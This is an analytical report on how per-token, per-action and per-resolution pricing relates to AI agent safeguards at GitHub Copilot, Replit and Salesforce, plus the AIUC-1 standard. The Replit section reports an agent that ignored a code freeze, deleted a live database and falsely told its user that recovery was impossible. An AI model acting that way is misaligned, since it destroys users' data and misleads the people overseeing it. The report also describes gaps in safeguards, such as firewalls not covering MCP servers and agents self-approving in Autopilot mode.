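GitHub buys many of the models from other companies, so its gain from those 32 credits depends on its margin. It also seems to have been short of computing capacity. In April it stopped letting businesses sign up for Copilot on their own, to protect reliability and performance. In late August it was still preparing to reopen Business and Enterprise sign-ups. A capacity shortage would have given GitHub less reason to sell extra checks that summer.

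### The safeguards and their prices

Copilot's cloud agent works on GitHub's computers and delivers its changes as a pull request. Programmers can also run Copilot on their own machines, for example in VS Code. The table covers both.

| Safeguard | Kind | Default | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewall around the cloud agent | Deterministic | On | No credits |
| Code scanning, dependency checks and secret scanning of the agent's code | Deterministic | On | No extra licence |
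| Limits on where the agent can save code, with human approval | Deterministic, with a person deciding | On, though each project decides whether merging needs approval | No credits, but reviewers' time |
| Sandbox on the user's computer | Deterministic | User or administrator turns it on | Included in the seat |
| AI code review | Context-based | On inside the cloud agent in March 2026, otherwise optional | Credits, plus computer time for private projects |
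| AI security detections | Context-based | Off | Credits |
| Model-based approval of actions in VS Code | Context-based | Off | Probably credits |

The firewall limits the cloud agent to GitHub's own services and a recommended list of addresses, mostly sites that supply software packages. It would probably have blocked the curl command that deleted PocketOS's database, unless an administrator had added the cloud provider to the list. But GitHub warns that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts from the command line, not MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools). A sophisticated attack may also bypass it.

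Three scans check the agent's code before the agent finishes. CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis program, looks for security flaws. A second scan compares newly added packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, and a third looks for passwords and access keys. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced the scans and an automatic AI review in October 2025, seven months before the billing change.

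These scans can still cause the agent to use tokens, because it tries to fix whatever they find. If a repair adds ten calls to the end of the 100-call session, it uses about 30 credits, roughly as much as the model-based check. GitHub can therefore earn token revenue from a free deterministic control, especially one that finds many problems.

Human review limits what the agent can do with its code. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent can save changes only to its own branches, which are lines of work separate from the project's main version. Automated workflows do not run until someone with write access approves them. If the project requires approval before a merge, the person who gave the agent the task cannot provide it.

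AI code review is the safeguard whose price changed most. Before June, a review used premium requests. It now uses credits and, in private projects, GitHub Actions minutes, which cover time on the computers that run the review. In March, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) listed the coding agent's built-in AI review among the checks that were free and on by default. GitHub's billing notice of April 27 applies the new charges to every Copilot review, with no exception for this one, so customers probably pay for it now.

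In VS Code, Copilot asks the user to approve risky commands, such as deletions, and runs common read-only ones without asking. With the "Assisted permissions" option, a model judges each tool call, and Copilot asks the user only about those the model does not approve. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still lists manual approval as the default and warns that the model can make mistakes. Since Copilot features that use AI models generally consume credits, this check probably does too.

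### What changed after June 1

Both kinds of safeguard expanded after June. The table lists the main changes that GitHub announced over the next three months or so.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Uses credits | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Sandbox for commands on the user's computer | No | Off |
| June 9 | Scans extended to Claude and Codex agents on GitHub | No | On |
| July 14 | AI security detections on pull requests | Yes | Off |
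| July 17 | Firewall around AI code review | No | On |
| July 20 | AI review of every pull request in projects using GitHub Code Quality | Yes | On, until GitHub reversed it |
| August 28 | Deeper AI review | Yes | Announced as the coming default |
| September 1 | AI approval of pull requests | Yes | Off |
| September 8 | Sandbox rules that organisations can enforce in JetBrains code editors | No | Administrators decide |

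The deterministic changes are poor support for the argument. GitHub extended the free scans to agents from Anthropic and OpenAI without requiring customers to buy a security licence (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). In July, it put code review behind a firewall and turned the firewall on for all projects, although the firewall does not work on computers that customers run themselves. GitHub made both changes after it began charging for tokens.

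GitHub's treatment of AI code review fits the argument better. On July 20, it released Code Quality, a code-checking tool, to Team and Enterprise Cloud customers. Turning the tool on also created a rule that requested a Copilot review of every pull request, including drafts, and another review each time someone uploaded changes. Customers paid for these reviews through their Copilot plans.

The cost of repeated reviews could add up quickly. Suppose a review costs 21 credits, the same as Chen's chat session, and a developer opens 20 pull requests a month. Reviewing each one once would use 420 credits, but reviewing each one five times would use 2,100, more than the 1,900 credits in a standard Business seat. A temporary promotion raised that allowance to 3,000 that summer.

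On August 7, GitHub turned off the automatic reviews because customers had said that "adding a reviewer should be your choice". It did not mention cost. The episode shows that a company that charges by the token will sometimes turn on a check that customers pay for by default, and that their objections can reverse the decision within three weeks.

On August 28, GitHub announced another change of default, to the "Balanced" level of review. It had just introduced two levels: "Lite" for simple changes, and "Balanced" for those that need deeper analysis by a model that reasons more. A deeper review presumably uses more credits, so of all the changes, this one best fits a wish to sell tokens. But it should also find more faults, and an organisation can still choose Lite as its own default. GitHub had also made reviews cheaper in June by giving the reviewing model better tools for exploring files,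 which a seller interested only in token sales would have had little reason to do.

GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) describes new AI checks for programming languages and frameworks that CodeQL, GitHub's deterministic code scanner, does not support. The checks use credits only when they run, and their findings do not block a merge. Because they do not replace CodeQL, they are not evidence that GitHub prefers checks it can bill for.

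However, AI approval could replace a human safeguard. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that Copilot's approval counts towards the number a project requires before a merge if an administrator allows it. The customer then spends credits on a decision that a colleague used to make. GitHub left the feature off by default and lets administrators limit it to certain files, which suggests that it did not expect most customers to want to replace human approval.

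VS Code also made it easier to run agents without human approval. In Autopilot mode, the agent approves its own actions and continues until it judges the task complete. Techzine reported that VS Code enabled Autopilot by default for all users in June. Manual approval was still the default in November, so the update appears to have made Autopilot available to everyone rather than making it the mode in which sessions start. Longer runs use more credits, but GitHub had already previewed Autopilot in March, when it still charged by the request.

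The timing of these changes is weak evidence about their cause. GitHub released the sandbox one day after the new billing began, so it must have developed the tool under the old system. Customers were also using AI review widely before the change. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Better models and the growing amount of code written by agents would have encouraged GitHub to expand AI review under any billing system.

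Annual subscribers continued to pay by the request until their plans expired, while monthly subscribers moved to credits, so the two groups allow a partial comparison. If GitHub had chosen safeguards to increase token sales, it would have had a reason to give the two groups different defaults. Its notices about review levels and AI approval list the same features for Pro and Pro+ without separating annual from monthly subscribers. But maintaining separate defaults for a shrinking group would have been a nuisance, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence of GitHub's motives.

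### How customers responded

Some subscribers said they had used up a month's credits in a day, according to *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com. Chen reports that heavy users of agents were paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscriptions. That would buy 65 to 109 of the $2.30 sessions, about three to five each working day. This is not an extraordinary workload for a programmer who relies on agents.

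Included usage fell in September, when the summer promotion ended. Credits dropped from $30 to $19 for a Business seat and from $70 to $39 for an Enterprise seat, as DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) had warned. Subscription prices did not change.

According to Chen, teams responded by giving more tasks to cheaper models and using prompt caching. Neither measure removes a safeguard, although a cheaper model may make more mistakes and so need more checking. GitHub had also begun reducing token use. In May, it reported that VS Code was caching prompts more effectively and loading some tool descriptions only when the agent needed them. GitHub was still paying for extra tokens then, but the savings also made the change less expensive for customers a few weeks later.

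GitHub also gave customers ways to limit their spending. Companies can pool their seats' credits and set budgets for the whole enterprise, a department or a single user. When the pool is empty, they can stop further use or pay for more. Individuals must set an additional budget before they can spend beyond their included credits.

The objections to automatic reviews in Code Quality are the closest evidence that customers cut checks to save credits, though they may have been about control more than money. A fall in the number of organisations that review every pull request would be better evidence, but GitHub would have to publish a new count to compare with the 12,000. Companies can already look for a fall in reviews in their own projects, because GitHub began reporting each project's daily review activity in July.

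A budget can also remove checks without anyone deciding to remove them. AI reviews draw on the same credits as the agents that write the code, so a team that reaches its cap in the third week of the month may get no AI reviews in the fourth. Copilot's agents would stop too, but people and any agents the team pays for elsewhere would still write code. The firewall and human approval rules would keep working because they use no credits.

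Metering has given GitHub's competitors a reason to advertise deterministic checks. Codacy, which sells code analysis from $18 per developer per month, points out in *GitHub Copilot Code Review used to be included* that its local scan uses no tokens, while GitHub charges twice for AI review. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GitHub's own scans of agents' code are also deterministic and need no extra licence.

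## Replit: a deleted database and the controls added afterwards

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes the code. Replit also hosts the finished app and its database, so it controls what the agent can reach. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live data, about two weeks after Replit began moving existing customers to a price that rises with the agent's work. Replit responded mainly by removing the agent's ability to change live data. The argument about per-token billing implies that a seller charging this way would instead add instructions or billed checks.

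### What the agent was told and what it deleted

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. He was building an app around a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin wrote on July 17 that three and a half days of work had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. At that rate, he expected to spend about $8,000 a month, and he was "not even mad about it".

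Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that Lemkin's replit.md file, Replit's counterpart of CLAUDE.md, contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code, but The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings in connection with fictional records that the agent had created.

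During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that returned nothing. It then ran a command that rebuilds the database's tables from the app's code, which wiped out every table. This deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

When asked about recovery, the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on July 19 that it had worked. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data himself, while HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* credits Replit. Tianzhou estimates that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of his time but no revenue, because the app was not yet in commercial use.

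According to The Stack, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Much of the detail comes from text the agent generated, including its explanation that it had "panicked", rather than from logs. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on July 20 that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable".

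The freeze that failed as a safeguard existed only as text for the model to read. The agent was still connected to the live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use. SaaStr says its team had never imagined that testing and real use would share a database. Stronger wording was unlikely to help after so many warnings, and when Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, the agent broke it within seconds.

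### What Replit changed

Masad announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode within days. The table also includes related changes that followed over the next year.

| Date | Change | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Separate development and production databases, first for new apps | Deterministic |
| August 1, 2025 | Agent can read Replit's documentation | Context-based |
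| August 8, 2025 | Rollback suggestions in the project history | Deterministic once the user starts a rollback |
| September 5, 2025 | Plan mode | Depends on what enforces it |
| October 24, 2025 | Automatic save point when the agent moves from planning to building | Deterministic |
| December 2025 | New development databases that can return to any save point | Deterministic |
| June 8, 2026 | Shutdown of older databases that copied apps shared | Deterministic |

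Replit addressed the deletion directly by separating the development database from the live one. Its *Development and production databases* explains that the agent can read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change it. If the agent ran the same command today, it would empty the tables used for testing. Users can still edit live data by hand.

Changes to the structure of the live database now go through the publishing process, in which Replit compares the two databases, flags any change that could remove data, and waits for the user's approval. According to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by Replit engineer Joe Thom, Replit chose a deterministic tool for this step. Users can still lose data by approving a change they don't understand. For example, when an app renames a table, Replit deletes the old table's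 contents unless the user confirms that it is a rename. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all the requests they saw, so the approval step may protect beginners less than keeping the two databases separate does.

Replit gave the agent access to the documentation in response to its false statement about recovery. A context-based safeguard makes sense here because code can restore a database but cannot ensure that a model describes the restore function correctly. According to The Stack, people could already read in Replit's introductory guide that a rollback also reversed database changes.

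Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) introduced Plan mode, which lets a user discuss and organise work before the agent builds anything. Plan mode is a deterministic control if Replit's code withholds the editing tools, and a context-based one if Replit only instructs the model not to edit. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. A user who goes back to building lets the agent change code again, and the separation protects only data.

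The protection also took longer to reach everyone than Masad's quick announcement might suggest. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* describes the July version as a beta for new apps. In apps with the older type of development database, users must turn on a separate production database when they publish. Apps with the newer type, which Replit introduced in December 2025, get one automatically if the development database contains data. Replit's late-2026 documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an old app uses the same database for development and production.

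### What a request costs

Replit used to charge $0.25 for each checkpoint, a save point that the agent creates when it finishes a piece of work. One request could produce several checkpoints, but each cost the same regardless of how much computation it took. Effort-based pricing replaced this with a single checkpoint per request, priced by the time and computation involved. According to Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, new users got the new pricing on June 18, 2025, and existing users began moving to it on July 2.

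Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap* lists the simplest requests at $0.06. Large requests can cost several dollars. At the old price, Lemkin's $607.70 would have bought about 2,400 checkpoints.

Some users objected at once, and a petition titled *Revert Replit's Pricing model* (2025) appeared on July 7. On July 11, a calculation error overcharged about 6% of paying users for a little over six hours. Replit refunded them and gave a $10 credit to everyone who had used the new pricing.

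Other users thought the new prices were fair. In the forum thread *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"*, a customer complained of paying $1.04 for eight minutes in which the agent fixed its own earlier mistake. Another replied that the same work would previously have created four or five checkpoints and cost $1.00 to $1.25. In *"Effort Based Pricing" seems real fair*, a user reported paying $8.78 for a job with 135 actions and about $2 for a follow-up with 15. The follow-up cost about twice as much per action, which could be fair if the agent had to reread a long session, but the user had no way to tell whether it had.

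The first complaint points to an incentive that has little to do with safety checks. A seller with usage-based pricing can charge for an error and then for its repair. In the best-known case, NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund. But few customers have an audience as large as Lemkin's, and those without one may be less likely to get a refund.

### Whether Replit profits from extra tokens

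In Lemkin's case, Replit was reselling Anthropic's models, since its agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Information reported that Replit's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, had ranged from −14% to 36% in 2025 because of the cost of models. Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* puts the margin at 23% and names model use as the biggest cost.

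The mostly cached model-based check added $0.32 to the example session. If Replit paid that amount for the tokens and its company-wide margin applied to the check, it would have lost 4 cents at the lowest margin, earned about 10 cents at 23%, and earned 18 cents at the highest. The margin on paid requests may have been higher, because the company-wide figure presumably includes the costs of free users and hosting. Replit therefore had some reason to sell more tokens in its better months, but a much weaker one than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

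Replit could also gain financially from the deterministic fix. It charges for a production database's storage and computing time, and until December 2025 it also charged for development databases by usage. Splitting one database into two could therefore increase a customer's bill without using extra tokens. Replit has since made development databases free, so the extra revenue was probably a minor consideration.

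### Why the separation was missing

Replit was already planning separate databases when Lemkin lost his. A Replit post about safer app building, which Plushcap summarises, announced the separation along with security scans and a sandbox for the agent. The post appears to date from May 2025, because Replit's changelog for May 16 introduces the same scans under the title "Safe vibe coding on Replit". That was a month before effort-based pricing began.

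So the new pricing cannot have caused the gap. Under the old system, Replit paid for extra tokens within a checkpoint, so it had a reason to prefer safeguards that used none. Sharing a database would not have increased token sales under either system, except through repair work after an accident.

Convenience better explains why Replit used a single database. A change made during testing worked immediately in the live app, and Thom's post says that this setup had made changes simpler. With separate databases, someone has to apply the change to the live one without damaging existing records, which many of Replit's customers have never done. After Replit separated the databases, a customer in the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync* accepted the reasons but found the change "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Other users suggested connecting the live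 app to the development database, which would undo the protection.

Replit probably left such a well-known risk in place for so long because it was rushing to keep up with its growth, had plenty of other work to do, and could easily postpone fixing a fault that had not yet caused it embarrassment. It launched its agent in September 2024, and The Information reports that annualised revenue rose from $2 million in August 2024 to $144 million in July 2025. Keeping test and live data apart is standard practice in software development, and customers had asked for it. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, one customer wanted to keep working on an app while real users were on it, and a reply advised building a workaround because Replit did not directly support separate environments.

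### Why Replit fixed it with code

Lemkin had already tried the cheapest context-based safeguard, a written instruction in capitals, and it had not worked. A model-based check might have recognised the command as destructive, but it would still have had to judge whether the user wanted the tables rebuilt, which is a normal request during development. Once the development and production databases were separate, no model had to make that judgement because code could check which database the agent was using.

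Publicity made the problem urgent. Lemkin's readers were software founders, whom Replit hoped to sell to, and Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" (building software by instructing an AI). Masad said that staff had worked through the weekend, and HackerNoon reports that Replit added the separate databases on the Monday.

Replit also had a financial reason to make a reliable fix. A customer spending $8,000 a month, as Lemkin expected to, would bring in about $1,840 in gross profit at a 23% margin. Replit would need to sell roughly 19,000 of the checks described above to replace that monthly profit. Even a seller with a healthy margin on tokens would have had little reason to risk another public deletion to protect its income from the checks.

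Low engineering cost explains Replit's first version better than it explains the later work. Replit could release separate databases within days because it had already planned them and the idea was familiar. Moving older apps to new databases and building a safe way to publish changes took many more months and brought in no token revenue. Publicity may explain the speed of the first release, but Replit was still closing the remaining gaps in 2026, when the story was old.

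The case is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the argument, though Replit's thin margin limits its weight.

### Replit in 2026

Replit has since added Free Mode, in which it pays for the tokens itself. Forlini (2026), in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*, reports that an 80% cut in the price of OpenAI's Luna model helped persuade Replit to use it for Free Mode. Core and Pro subscribers can do everyday work in Free Mode up to an allowance. Paid modes still use effort-based pricing, and Replit asks for confirmation before paid work starts.

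The two modes give Replit opposite incentives, as subscriptions and API billing do for Anthropic. According to Replit's documentation, every app gets two databases, with no exception for either mode. We would expect this if safety determined the design, but it is weak evidence, because keeping the databases separate uses no tokens and Replit would gain nothing by removing the separation for paying customers.

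In November, Replit (2026) introduced Missions, in which a group of agents works towards a goal within a budget and limits set by the customer. In Replit's example, the agents spent two days building a monitoring system on a budget of $3,000, enough for about 1,300 of the $2.30 sessions. Nobody could review that much work action by action, so automatic controls matter more. Replit also suggests winning a company's first ten paying enterprise customers as a goal. A read-only connection can protect the company's records during such a mission, but it cannot detect when an agent makes a promise to a customer that the company would not want to keep.

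## Salesforce Agentforce: pricing by action and scripted rules

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that answer customers, update records and issue refunds. Salesforce has charged for these agents by the conversation, action, employee and resolved request, but rarely by the token, so Salesforce itself pays for most of the text they read. If billing shapes safeguards, Salesforce should therefore prefer short fixed rules to long instructions. It introduced a language for fixed rules in October 2025, but its prices favour such rules less consistently than that would lead one to expect.

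### From conversations to actions

Agentforce launched in 2024 at $2 per conversation. Salesforce later explained that a question about opening hours cost the same as a diagnosis based on a machine's sensor data. Salesforce paid for all the tokens, so it earned less from a long conversation than from a short one. Mansfield also describes buyers' sticker shock and confusion about what counted as a conversation.

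In May 2025, Salesforce added a price of $0.10 per action, which made simple tasks cheaper. Salesforce estimated that an agent could compare two products for a customer and book a sales meeting in three to six actions, for $0.30 to $0.60. The old price per conversation was lower only for conversations with more than 20 actions.

Salesforce has since dropped the limit of 10,000 tokens per action. Under that limit, an action of 20,001 tokens counted as three actions, according to the cost calculator Saturday Admin. Salesforce now counts each standard action once, "irrespective of the number of tokens processed", according to its help pages, as quoted in Zaa's *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* (2026).

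| What the customer pays for | Price | Who pays for extra tokens | Who pays for an extra action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, from 2024 | $2 | Salesforce | Salesforce |
| Action, 2025 terms | $0.10 | Salesforce up to 10,000 tokens, then the customer | Customer |
| Action, late 2026 terms | $0.10 | Salesforce | Customer |
| Unmetered use by one employee | $125 a month | Salesforce | Salesforce |
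| Resolved request, from July 2026 | $2 | Salesforce | Salesforce |

The last three prices are the main ones for new customers. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* still listed conversations at $2 each in August 2026, but Zaa found no price for them there by November.

Salesforce still bills for one part of the product nearly by the token. Some customers pay for AI features built into other Salesforce software, such as suggested replies for service staff, in blocks of 2,000 tokens. A prompt and answer totalling 6,500 tokens count as four blocks and cost 8 cents at the standard rate.

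### Agent Script and a refund request

Salesforce said it introduced Agent Script to make Agentforce more reliable. In the older version, Salesforce explains, the model made every decision as it went along, and identical requests could lead to different results. Salesforce considered this acceptable for many conversations but not for approving loans or deciding which patients to treat first. In *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, Shrivastava (2026) gives the simpler example of a company that can tell a model to verify customers before sharing their order details but cannot guarantee that the model will do so every time.

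Agent Script lets a developer combine fixed steps with instructions to the model. The developer can make an action run at a set point, or let the model choose whether and when to run it. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, places Agent Script at the top of six levels of control. At the lowest level, the model chooses actions without instructions. The levels in between add instructions, company data, stored variables and fixed actions.

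Refunds are one of the jobs that need a strict procedure, according to Inaba (2025), in *AIエージェント開発の悩みを解決!Agent Scriptとハイブリッド推論のすすめ*. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a $60 kettle that arrived cracked, and the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. A script could handle the request like this:

1. The model reads the message, recognises a refund request and passes it to the part of the agent that handles refunds. Salesforce does not charge for this step.
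2. The script runs an action that identifies the customer, for 20 credits. The model cannot skip it.
3. The script runs a second action, also for 20 credits, which fetches the order. It stores the price and delivery date as variables, at no charge.
4. The model asks what is wrong with the kettle and decides whether the answer describes a fault that the shop covers.
5. Code compares the price and date with the shop's limits. If the order is outside them, the script hands the request to a person, which is also free.
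6. If the order is within the limits, the script runs the refund action for another 20 credits, and the model writes the reply.

The shop pays $0.30. A customer cannot persuade the agent to refund a $150 order, because the model does not make that comparison. But the customer can still lie about the crack, and the model can misjudge whether a scratch counts as a fault. A fixed step can also be weak. In Salesforce's example of an order enquiry, the agent authenticates customers by asking for their email address, which many other people may know. Agent Script could guarantee that the agent asks, but the shop would still need a better test of identity.

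### Whether pricing by the action favours the script

The shop could also apply its refund policy without a script by putting the whole policy in the agent's instructions, having an action fetch the policy when needed, or having a second model review each refund. The table is based on three assumptions: the policy is 5,000 tokens long, the agent calls its model six times per request, and the second model reads 10,000 tokens, including the policy. Token prices are the Claude Opus 5.5 rates used earlier, though Salesforce may pay less.

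| How the shop applies its policy | Billed actions | Shop pays | Salesforce's cost for the extra text | Left for Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the instructions | 3 | $0.30 | $0.03 | $0.27 |
| Policy fetched by an action | 4 | $0.40 | $0.03 | $0.37 |
| Review by a second model, run as an action | 4 | $0.40 | $0.04 | $0.36 |
| Limits written in Agent Script | 3 | $0.30 | $0 | $0.30 |

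Salesforce earns 3 cents more from the script than from the long instructions, as we would expect when the seller pays for tokens, but 6 or 7 cents less than from the two methods that add an action. A seller that charges per action profits from using fewer tokens in each action and from selling more actions. Per-action pricing can therefore encourage unnecessary checks, much as per-token pricing can, if each check counts as an action.

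The dates don't fit a pricing motive well either. Salesforce had a strong reason to save tokens from the start, when $2 had to cover a conversation of any length. Agent Script was still a pilot in October 2025, with a public beta planned for November (Winkelmeyer, 2025). By then, customers were paying for extra actions and for very long ones. The dates don't rule out a wish to save tokens, though, because a new programming language takes time to build and Salesforce may have started on it under the old price.

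Reliability alone is enough to explain the use of scripts. A shop with 1,000 such refunds a month pays Salesforce $300, and replacing the long instructions with a script saves Salesforce about $30 of that. If the shop leaves because the agent refunds the wrong orders, Salesforce loses the full $300. A bank that cannot predict how an agent will treat a loan application may never become a customer.

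Salesforce includes Agent Script in the free package that customers need before they can use credits. But Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, says Agent Script does not replace the existing ways of setting up an agent. Each customer has to write its own limits, and one that writes none may still rely on instructions. Agent Script is therefore better evidence of what Salesforce thinks customers need than of what Salesforce is willing to turn on by default.

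### Selling deterministic controls as token savings

Salesforce also promotes some deterministic controls as a way to cut token costs. Sumeet Agrawal, a Salesforce vice-president responsible for data and AI governance products, makes this case in a July 2026 Fortune commentary, *Salesforce VP on the leaky AI pipeline* (Agrawal, 2026). Agrawal argues that cheaper tokens will not control costs for companies whose agents read too much. The first remedy is deterministic matching, in which code merges conflicting records of the same customer before an agent reads them. The second is governed data, which carries permissions, quality ratings and a record of its origin, so that an agent goes straight to an approved source.

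Agrawal claims that agents given raw data use five to ten times as many tokens as necessary, but cites no measurement. The commentary also recommends products that Agrawal's employer sells, including Informatica's record-matching software and Data 360, Salesforce's customer data platform. Salesforce had completed its purchase of Informatica eight months earlier (Salesforce, 2025).

A customer who pays Salesforce by the action would not receive most of these savings. If cleaner data halves the tokens in an action, the action still costs $0.10 and Salesforce keeps the difference. The customer saves only if the agent needs fewer actions, or if the customer pays for tokens elsewhere, such as for another company's agents.

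Salesforce also charges for the matching itself. On its August 2026 rate card, unifying a million rows of customer data costs 75,000 credits, or $375 at the list price. At the $10 to $15 per million tokens that Agrawal uses, a customer would have to save 25 to 38 million tokens to recover that. A seller can charge for a deterministic control in another unit, here rows, so usage-based pricing does not always work against such controls.

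Selling governance as a way to save tokens can also change what customers expect it to do. Agrawal wants governance to be "a routing signal instead of a checkpoint", which makes sense for reducing wasted searches, but a checkpoint stops an agent from opening files it has no right to see. A company that buys these tools mainly to save tokens should still make sure that the permissions block access as well as redirect the agent.

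### Payment for resolved requests

Charging per result removes the reason to sell extra actions but creates a different risk. The customer service agent Fin costs $0.99 per resolved request, and Salesforce's own version, Help Agent, costs $2. Salesforce now owns both, so they are no longer independent examples, although it set Help Agent's price before completing its purchase of Fin.

Both sellers pay for the tokens, so they benefit from fixed rules that reduce token use. Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* quotes the editor Peter Chittum, who points out that such a price works only if computing is cheap and the agent usually succeeds. The seller also needs the request to count as resolved, so its revenue depends on how "resolved" is defined.

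Salesforce promises not to charge if a customer asks for a person or "walks away unhappy", but the billing rule that Zaa describes is less generous. A session counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the agent does not hand it over and the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative. It also counts if the feedback is explicitly positive. A session can therefore count as resolved when the customer gives up without leaving feedback, as under Fin's rule.

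For the refund request, the table compares what Salesforce charges for the scripted agent, which it bills per action, with what it charges for Help Agent.

| How the request ends | Paid by the action | Paid by the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent grants the refund and the customer is satisfied | $0.30 | $2 |
| The agent hands the request to a person | $0.20 | $0 |
| The agent refuses and the customer leaves without comment | $0.20 | $2 |
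| The agent refuses and the customer leaves negative feedback | $0.20 | $0 |

When an agent hands a customer over to a person, a seller that charges per action loses at most the 10 cents for the refund action, while one that charges per resolution loses its whole fee, even if a person is plainly the right choice. The per-resolution seller therefore gains if its agent is slow to offer a person or makes one hard to find, since some customers will give up. It also gains if the agent gives refunds too freely, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably be satisfied, and the shop, not the seller, pays for the kettle.

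At high volume, small changes in the number of enquiries counted as resolved can add a lot to a customer's bill. Salesforce reports that Agentforce handled 4.3 million enquiries on Salesforce's own help site and resolved 70% of them. For a paying customer with that many enquiries, a resolution rate one percentage point higher would add $86,000 to the bill. Salesforce puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%, which works out at about 75 cents per conversation. Sellers advertise these rates as well as billing by them, so a loose definition of a resolution both raises their bills and improves the rates they advertise. Help Agent also counts a voice call of more than ten minutes as more than one resolution, so the seller can earn more from a slow agent than from a quick one.

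There is no evidence that either product is designed to avoid handovers or inflate its count. A shop whose customers keep returning with the same problem would eventually notice, and might switch to a competitor. The shop can also cheat the seller. Martin warns that people could keep an agent busy and then claim to be dissatisfied, leaving Salesforce to pay for the tokens. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects buyers and sellers to haggle over what counts as an outcome.

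A shop can protect itself without settling that argument. It can ask a sample of the customers who left without comment whether they got what they needed. It can also set the handover rule in code, as in step 5 of the refund script, so that every refund above $100 goes to a person, regardless of what the seller would earn by keeping the case with the agent.

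## What enterprise buyers require, and what the required controls cost

Large companies and governments can refuse to buy an agent that lacks the controls they want. A seller has to build deterministic controls if these buyers insist on them, even if it would rather sell tokens. But if the buyers accept any evidence that an agent is safe, the seller can choose whichever safeguard earns it the most.

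### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private American firm, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. AIUC-accredited auditors check a seller's controls, AIUC tests the agent, and AIUC then issues a certificate that the seller can show to customers. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to financial regulators in July 2026, includes the full text of the standard.

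Each requirement lists controls that a seller "should" have, and many also list controls it "may" add. The table gives the ones that matter most here.

| Control | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Limits on the data, tools and services the agent can reach | Should |
| Validation and authorisation of tool calls | Should |
| Rate limits and transaction caps | Should |
| Logs of tool calls and other activity | Should |
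| Automated filtering of what users send to the model | Should |
| Outside tests of tool calls at least every three months | Should |
| Sandbox for code the agent runs | May |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | May |
| Tamper-evident logs | May |
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Part of an optional requirement |

AIUC therefore expects deterministic controls on tools. Its examples of ways to limit an agent's reach, such as dividing up the network or having each service check the agent's authorisation, are all enforced in code. A written instruction to the agent would probably not satisfy an auditor.

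For some other risks, an instruction to the model may be enough. To keep passwords out of the code an agent writes, a seller can guide the model through its standing instructions, scan the finished files, or block any file that contains a password. AIUC gives all three as examples, but the first works only if the model follows the instructions.

The certificate also leaves out some of the strongest controls. A buyer cannot tell from it whether a product has a sandbox or whether a person approves payments. AIUC lists the ability to freeze the system as an example of what a seller might include in its plans for handling failures, but the requirement to let users stop the agent themselves is optional.

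The required controls would have addressed part of what went wrong at PocketOS, whose agent used a key with broad permissions. AIUC's examples of safe storage include restricting each credential to a particular tool and session. But a certificate held by the seller of a coding agent does not restrict the keys that a customer leaves where the agent can find them. AIUC warns that certifying a provider does not show that a customer has configured the product properly.

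AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assessors could produce "correlated false confidence". In Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC and the audit firm Schellman estimate that the 100-page audit report replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over a buyer's questionnaire. Both companies profit from the certificate, so the figure is probably too high. But if it is even roughly right, many buyers will never ask about the controls that AIUC left optional.

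### Banks and the US government

AIUC was replying to draft practices for financial firms that use AI, published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation. By AIUC's account, the draft covers least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), limits on tools and transactions, points at which a person must approve, kill switches, and monitoring of each action. These are mostly deterministic controls, but AIUC describes the draft as a "technology-neutral menu of practices", so a bank can choose among them.

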